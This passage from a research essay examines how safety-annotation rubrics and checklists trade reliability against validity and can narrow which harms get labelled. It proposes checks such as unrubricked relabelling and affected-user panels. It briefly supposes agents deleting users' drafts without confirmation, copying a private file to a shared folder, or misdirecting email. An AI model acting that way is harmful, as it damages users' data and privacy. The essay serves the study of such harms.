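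Evidence from surgery supports the critics more strongly. In a 1996 examination, Regehr and colleagues had 53 surgical residents perform eight simulated procedures. For each procedure, one surgeon completed a checklist and then gave an overall rating, while a second gave only an overall rating. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the first surgeon's overall ratings raised this to 71%. Overall ratings were also more consistent across procedures, with a reliability of 0.85 when given alone and 0.89 when given after a checklist, compared with 0.79 for the checklist.

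The checklist therefore lost some validity without gaining consistency between stations. Checklists also have little advantage in agreement between examiners, which is a separate measure. In pooled results from simulation-based assessments in the health professions, reliability between examiners was 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for overall ratings. The two formats also usually had similar relationships with other measures of skill.

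Van der Vleuten, Norman and de Graaff (1991), in *Pitfalls in the pursuit of objectivity*, argued that splitting a judgment into small countable items is only one technique for pursuing objectivity. They argued that it does not automatically make scores more reliable and can make what they measure trivial. In *Assessing the assessment in emergency care training*, checklists had limited validity, and reliability between raters was only 0.30 for whether residents acted correctly and 0.39 for whether they acted in time.

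Other checklists have been both reliable and valid. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians who performed heart scans. The checklist and overall ratings both distinguished levels of expertise, and the checklist was more reliable. Its authors suggest that a five-point scale helped, since most checklists allow only yes or no. The physicians also all scanned a healthy person under standard conditions, so the checklist did not have to cover unexpected events, which are more likely in agent trajectories.

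The choice of items can matter more than the format. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) compared 155 students' scores on long and short checklists for six simulated patients. The long lists had about 20 items each, and the short ones kept only those that four clinicians picked as helping to tell competing diagnoses apart. The actors who played the patients filled in the short lists more accurately (a kappa of 0.84, against 0.75 for the long ones). The items on the short lists also separated strong students from weak ones better.

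These short lists covered less but were better measures of clinical reasoning, which the school wanted to assess, because the dropped items were ones that students could perform without thinking. A safety team should be wary of choosing items this way. If agents email the wrong person in one run out of 500, a question about misdirected emails will almost never distinguish between trajectories, but it may be the only question that detects this harm.

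A checklist can also hide disagreement among the people who wrote it. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* notes that doctors often disagree about which items to include and how to weight them, and cites a review in which only 41% of 29 papers described how their checklists were developed. Examiners who agree on every item may therefore be applying one side's choice of items and weights. The thesis *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies* raises the possibility that generic rating scales, which give overall ratings, also represent clinical expertise too narrowly.

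The medical evidence contradicts the idea that raters must give up validity to gain agreement. It applies only partly to safety labels, because most of these researchers judged validity by how well scores tracked training, and agent runs have no equivalent of years in residency. The overall ratings in the surgical study also came from surgeons, and lay annotators giving overall scores to agent runs would have less expertise to draw on.

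### A stricter codebook and the labels it replaced

*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) shows more directly how a definition can change while agreement looks good. Experts judged whether pairs of Chinese government directives belonged to the same policy domain. The earlier reference labels followed an instruction to mark a pair unrelated only if the subjects clearly differed. The final codebook required both directives to regulate the same programme, regime or initiative. Two cities' separate rules on gas supply would share a subject but fail this test.

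Two experts independently applied the stricter codebook to 119 pairs. They agreed on 88.2% (a kappa of 0.73), but each matched the earlier labels on only about 43% to 45%. One expert called 36 pairs related and the other called 40, so both called 31 related and 74 unrelated. The experts were consistently applying a different rule from the one behind the earlier labels, because careless experts would not have matched each other so often.

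Two newly trained annotators shifted in the same direction. They studied a guide and 90 worked examples, then labelled 30 more pairs that had all previously been labelled related. They agreed on 25 pairs, but one rejected 15 and the other 14. Chang and colleagues chose disputed cases for about half of this test, so the rejection rate would be lower on ordinary pairs.

These results show that the definition changed, but not which definition is right. Two people can apply a bad rule as consistently as a good one, and the earlier labels also followed a rule that somebody chose. Chang and colleagues write that calibration "does not by itself adjudicate the gate", meaning the test for a shared domain. The study also does not show that strictness raised agreement, since it compares strict experts' labels with the earlier ones, not pairs of experts under each rule.

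Reasons other than agreement figures can settle some cases. In a separate audit, the researchers examined 158 pairs that came from different jurisdictions or had an unclear relationship, and changed 60 labels to "unrelated" because one prefecture cannot revise another's policy. This reason is persuasive for a dataset about how later directives change earlier ones, but someone collecting every rule on gas safety would want to keep many of the same pairs.

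Suppose a safety team's old labels counted every unconfirmed deletion as unsafe, and its new rubric counts only the deletion of files that the user said to keep. A run in which an agent deleted drafts without confirmation while tidying would change from unsafe to safe if the user hadn't said to keep them. Annotators trained on the new rubric would agree on the new label, so the team couldn't detect the change from agreement alone. If it had kept its old labels, it could compare them with the new ones, and the mismatch would lead it to ask whether lost drafts should count as harm.

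### Harms outside the categories

Annotators sometimes notice harms that their form gives them no way to record. Wang, Díaz and colleagues, in *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), analysed 5,372 comments on 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images. The 637 annotators rated how harmful each image was to them and to others, and could say whether it was biased, sexually explicit or violent and explain their answers in their own words.

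Many comments described something the categories did not cover. Distorted faces and red paint that looked like blood frightened annotators, and some worried that an image could bring back a viewer's past trauma. Annotators mentioned fear more than any other emotion, 233 times. Nearly half of these mentions concerned violent images, but the next largest group concerned images marked as not harmful. Other annotators objected to the prompt even though they considered the image harmless.

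A listed harm could also distract annotators from another. When an image contained nudity, annotators sometimes focused on it and gave less weight to a stereotype or violence in the same image. Wang and colleagues suggest asking annotators for a primary and a secondary label. In agent trajectories, an obvious deletion could similarly distract annotators from the fact that the agent copied a private file to a shared folder.

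Not every comment identifies a gap that a safety rubric should fill. Distress to survivors of an attack is a plausible harm, but the remark in the study's title only describes an odd picture. The comments also came disproportionately from a few annotators. A third wrote none, and 90 wrote more than 20 each.

All the annotators used the same categories, so the study cannot show that the categories made anyone overlook a harm. The annotators who wrote these comments had noticed the problem, and they could rate an image as highly harmful whatever categories they chose. A team would lose this information later if it kept only the category labels and discarded the comments.

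Category definitions can also have gaps before anyone labels a case. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) examined 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies, classifiers, benchmarks and policy frameworks. Only 15 categories described the user's own situation, and in ten of those the AI system was the source of the harm. None covered continuing harm to the user by another person. One child-safety benchmark has a category for domestic harm and neglect, but its definition concerns what the model must not say.

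Annotators using such categories could all agree that a chatbot's reply broke no rule, even though the child it was talking to had described violence at home. The audit was a count of definitions, not labelled conversations, so it does not show how often this happens.

### Whether tighter rubrics miss unlisted harms

*Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) comes close to testing whether a more detailed safety rubric reduces validity. The researchers had a language model write a rubric for each of 3,489 prompts. Each rubric listed an average of four or five harms that a response might contain, along with exemptions for behaviour that should not count as unsafe. Three model judges then assessed responses using a general safety instruction, the written policy for the relevant category, or the prompt's own rubric.

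| Instructions | Kappa between pairs of judges | Match with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| General safety instruction | 0.56 to 0.77 | 80.5% to 87.3% |
| Policy for the category | 0.53 to 0.80 | 82.6% to 86.9% |
| Rubric for the prompt | 0.83 to 0.86 | 89.4% to 95.3% |

Agreement rose, and so did the match with human labels. The closer match is evidence of validity only if the people who assigned those labels judged the responses without the rubrics. If they used the rubrics too, judges given the same criteria would match them more often just because they shared those criteria. The category policies hardly helped, which suggests that the gain came from fitting the criteria to each case rather than from longer instructions.

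However, the experiment provides little evidence about unlisted harms. The prompts and rubrics came from the same list of 84 harm categories, so a harm outside the list was unlikely to appear in the test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may miss rare, emerging or highly local harms.

Agreement with human labels also counts missed harms and false alarms together. On the 236 responses that people labelled, the best judge's mismatches fell from 30 to 11. The exemptions exist to prevent false alarms, so the improvement could be mostly fewer false alarms, and the percentages would look the same if the judge had missed a few more harms. A judge can also be consistent but wrong, as Im's automated judge was.

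A tighter rubric can also make graders stricter. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had language models grade how serious it would be to omit particular facts from a clinical note. Two models grading without a rubric had a kappa of 0.18. With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, though the pair of models and the facts also changed. Models using the rubric graded more severely than those without it.

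This result shows that graders do not always converge by becoming more lenient, but it does not show that the stricter grades were right. An independent clinician gave the same grade in 9 of 12 further cases and was within one grade in the other three. The clinician applied the same rubric, so this comparison mainly tests whether someone else could follow the rubric.

A bad rubric can mislead people as well as models. In *RubricBench* (2026), annotators chose the better of two responses, once with human-written rubrics and once with model-written ones. They struggled when they had to follow poor model-written rubrics. In one of the benchmark's safety examples, a rubric put literal obedience to the user's instruction above safety, and content that broke policy was accepted as a result. But the study compared good rubrics with bad ones rather than detailed rubrics with vague ones, so detail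 may not have been the problem.

A more direct test would randomly assign annotators to a general or detailed rubric and have both groups label trajectories with planted harms, only some of which the detailed rubric would list. If annotators found 60% of the unlisted harms with the general rubric and 40% with the detailed one, the researchers would need about 97 independent judgments per rubric to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each annotator judged many trajectories, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

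### The case for a written standard

A vague rubric can also leave out harm. An annotator who marks the tidying run as safe may be using a definition of harm that excludes lost drafts, and nobody will know. Another annotator may exclude something else. Annotators will agree less, but their definitions will be no broader and will be much harder to examine.

Röttger and colleagues defend prescriptive annotation partly because a written guideline shows which belief the labels encode, so people can review and challenge it. The audit of 174 safety categories was possible because the categories had written definitions. Chang and colleagues could likewise correct 60 labels because they had an explicit rule about jurisdictions to check them against.

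A written standard is also easier to widen. If a user complains about lost drafts, the team can add a rule about unconfirmed deletions, search for trajectories that contain them and have annotators relabel those. With a vague rubric, the team would have to guess which annotators had considered lost drafts harmful.

This seems a good reason to prefer explicit rubrics if people outside the team can read them and get them changed, but often they cannot. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's 300-page guidelines for moderators reached the press through a whistleblower in 2021. A team can still inspect its own definition of harm in an unpublished rubric, but the people most likely to notice a missing harm may never see it.

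### Checks for narrowing

The simplest check is to add an "other harm" option to the form, with space for an explanation. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at a company that evaluates AI systems. Experts give a free-text reason with each rating, and the company revises its written standard when disagreement persists. A team worried about narrowing would also have to read the reasons given in cases where everyone agreed, because annotators who all overlook the same harm won't disagree about it.

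Many annotators will leave an optional box empty, as a third of those in the image study did. Models also have trouble with open questions. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs for model judges on clinical notes, and none reliably flagged notes with missing information more often than complete ones. Two methods that listed the facts from the consultation and then checked the note for each one did better, finding 25% and 37% of the faulty notes with false-alarm rates of 3% and 6%. In another study they cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may need less help than models with open questions.

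For trajectories, a team could list every change the agent made and ask annotators whether anyone might reasonably object to each one. The list for the tidying run would include two new folders, the moved files and two deleted documents. Because the list is based on the agent's actions rather than known types of harm, annotators could notice a harm that the rubric's writers never considered.

A second check is to have people label a sample without the rubric. *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of comparison with the image ratings from Rastogi's study, in which only the trained raters followed strict rules. But specialists and crowds differ in more than their instructions, so it would be better to recruit annotators from one pool and randomly assign who sees the rubric.

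In an example of the check with invented numbers, annotators using a rubric have labelled 200 trajectories as unsafe and 1,800 as safe. The team randomly selects 300 of those labelled safe and mixes in some labelled unsafe, so that the earlier labels cannot be guessed. People who have not seen the rubric then review the mixed set and flag 36 of the 300 that had been labelled safe. A panel that includes users of the agent reviews those 36.

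| Panel's decision | Flagged cases | Share of the 300 | Estimate for all 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that the rubric covers but annotators missed | 9 | 3% | 54 |
| Harm that the rubric leaves out | 12 | 4% | 72 |
| Not harmful | 15 | 5% | 90 |

If the panel also confirms 180 of the 200 trajectories originally labelled unsafe, the estimated number of harmful trajectories is 180 + 54 + 72 = 306. Annotators originally labelled 180 of these (59%) unsafe. They missed 72 (24%) because of narrowing and 54 because of annotator error. More training on the rubric might recover some of the 54 but would not recover any of the 72.

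Finding 12 cases in a sample of 300 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%, or roughly 41 to 124 of the 1,800 trajectories. Even a sample with no cases would be compatible with up to about 18 in the full set. The estimate of 72 is also too low if people without the rubric overlook some of the same harms. If they notice only 60% of the harms that the rubric leaves out, the true number is closer to 120.

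The panel needs people affected by the agent's actions, because annotators may misjudge what bothers other people. In the image study, white annotators gave an average score of 1.04 out of 4 for harm to others, while Black annotators gave 1.09 for harm to themselves. The difference is small, but if the white annotators were allowing for the most affected viewers, their average should have been well above 1.09.

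Affected people cannot report harm they do not know about, such as a copied password, so a team should also compare its labels with what happened. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) gave model judges the same definition of harm but different evidence. In two test environments, a judge that read only the trajectory found 53% of confirmed harms. Adding the verdicts of a second judge, which inspected the files and other data the agent left behind, raised this to 94%. In a third, the share rose from 67% to 77%. Since the definition stayed the same, a team that finds missed harms should check whether the trajectory contained the evidence before it attributes them to the rubric.

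Records of real incidents offer a broader comparison. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) maps harms from more than 1,500 AI incidents onto 66 types. It tests each type by asking whether some harms would become impossible to express without it. A safety team could have annotators apply its rubric to reported incidents involving agents, then count the incidents they label safe or cannot place in any category. Incident collections contain only what somebody noticed and reported, so a rubric that covers every recorded incident may still be too narrow.

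Finally, a team can count the cases that each decision excludes. Whenever it revises the rubric, annotators can label a fixed random sample under the old and new versions. The team can then publish how many trajectories changed from unsafe to safe and why. The count should also include items removed as ambiguous, such as the eight that Shang and colleagues dropped from *AURA-EVAL*. If a revision raises kappa from 0.60 to 0.75 and moves 40 of 500 trajectories from unsafe to safe, readers can look at those 40 and judge whether the agents did any harm.
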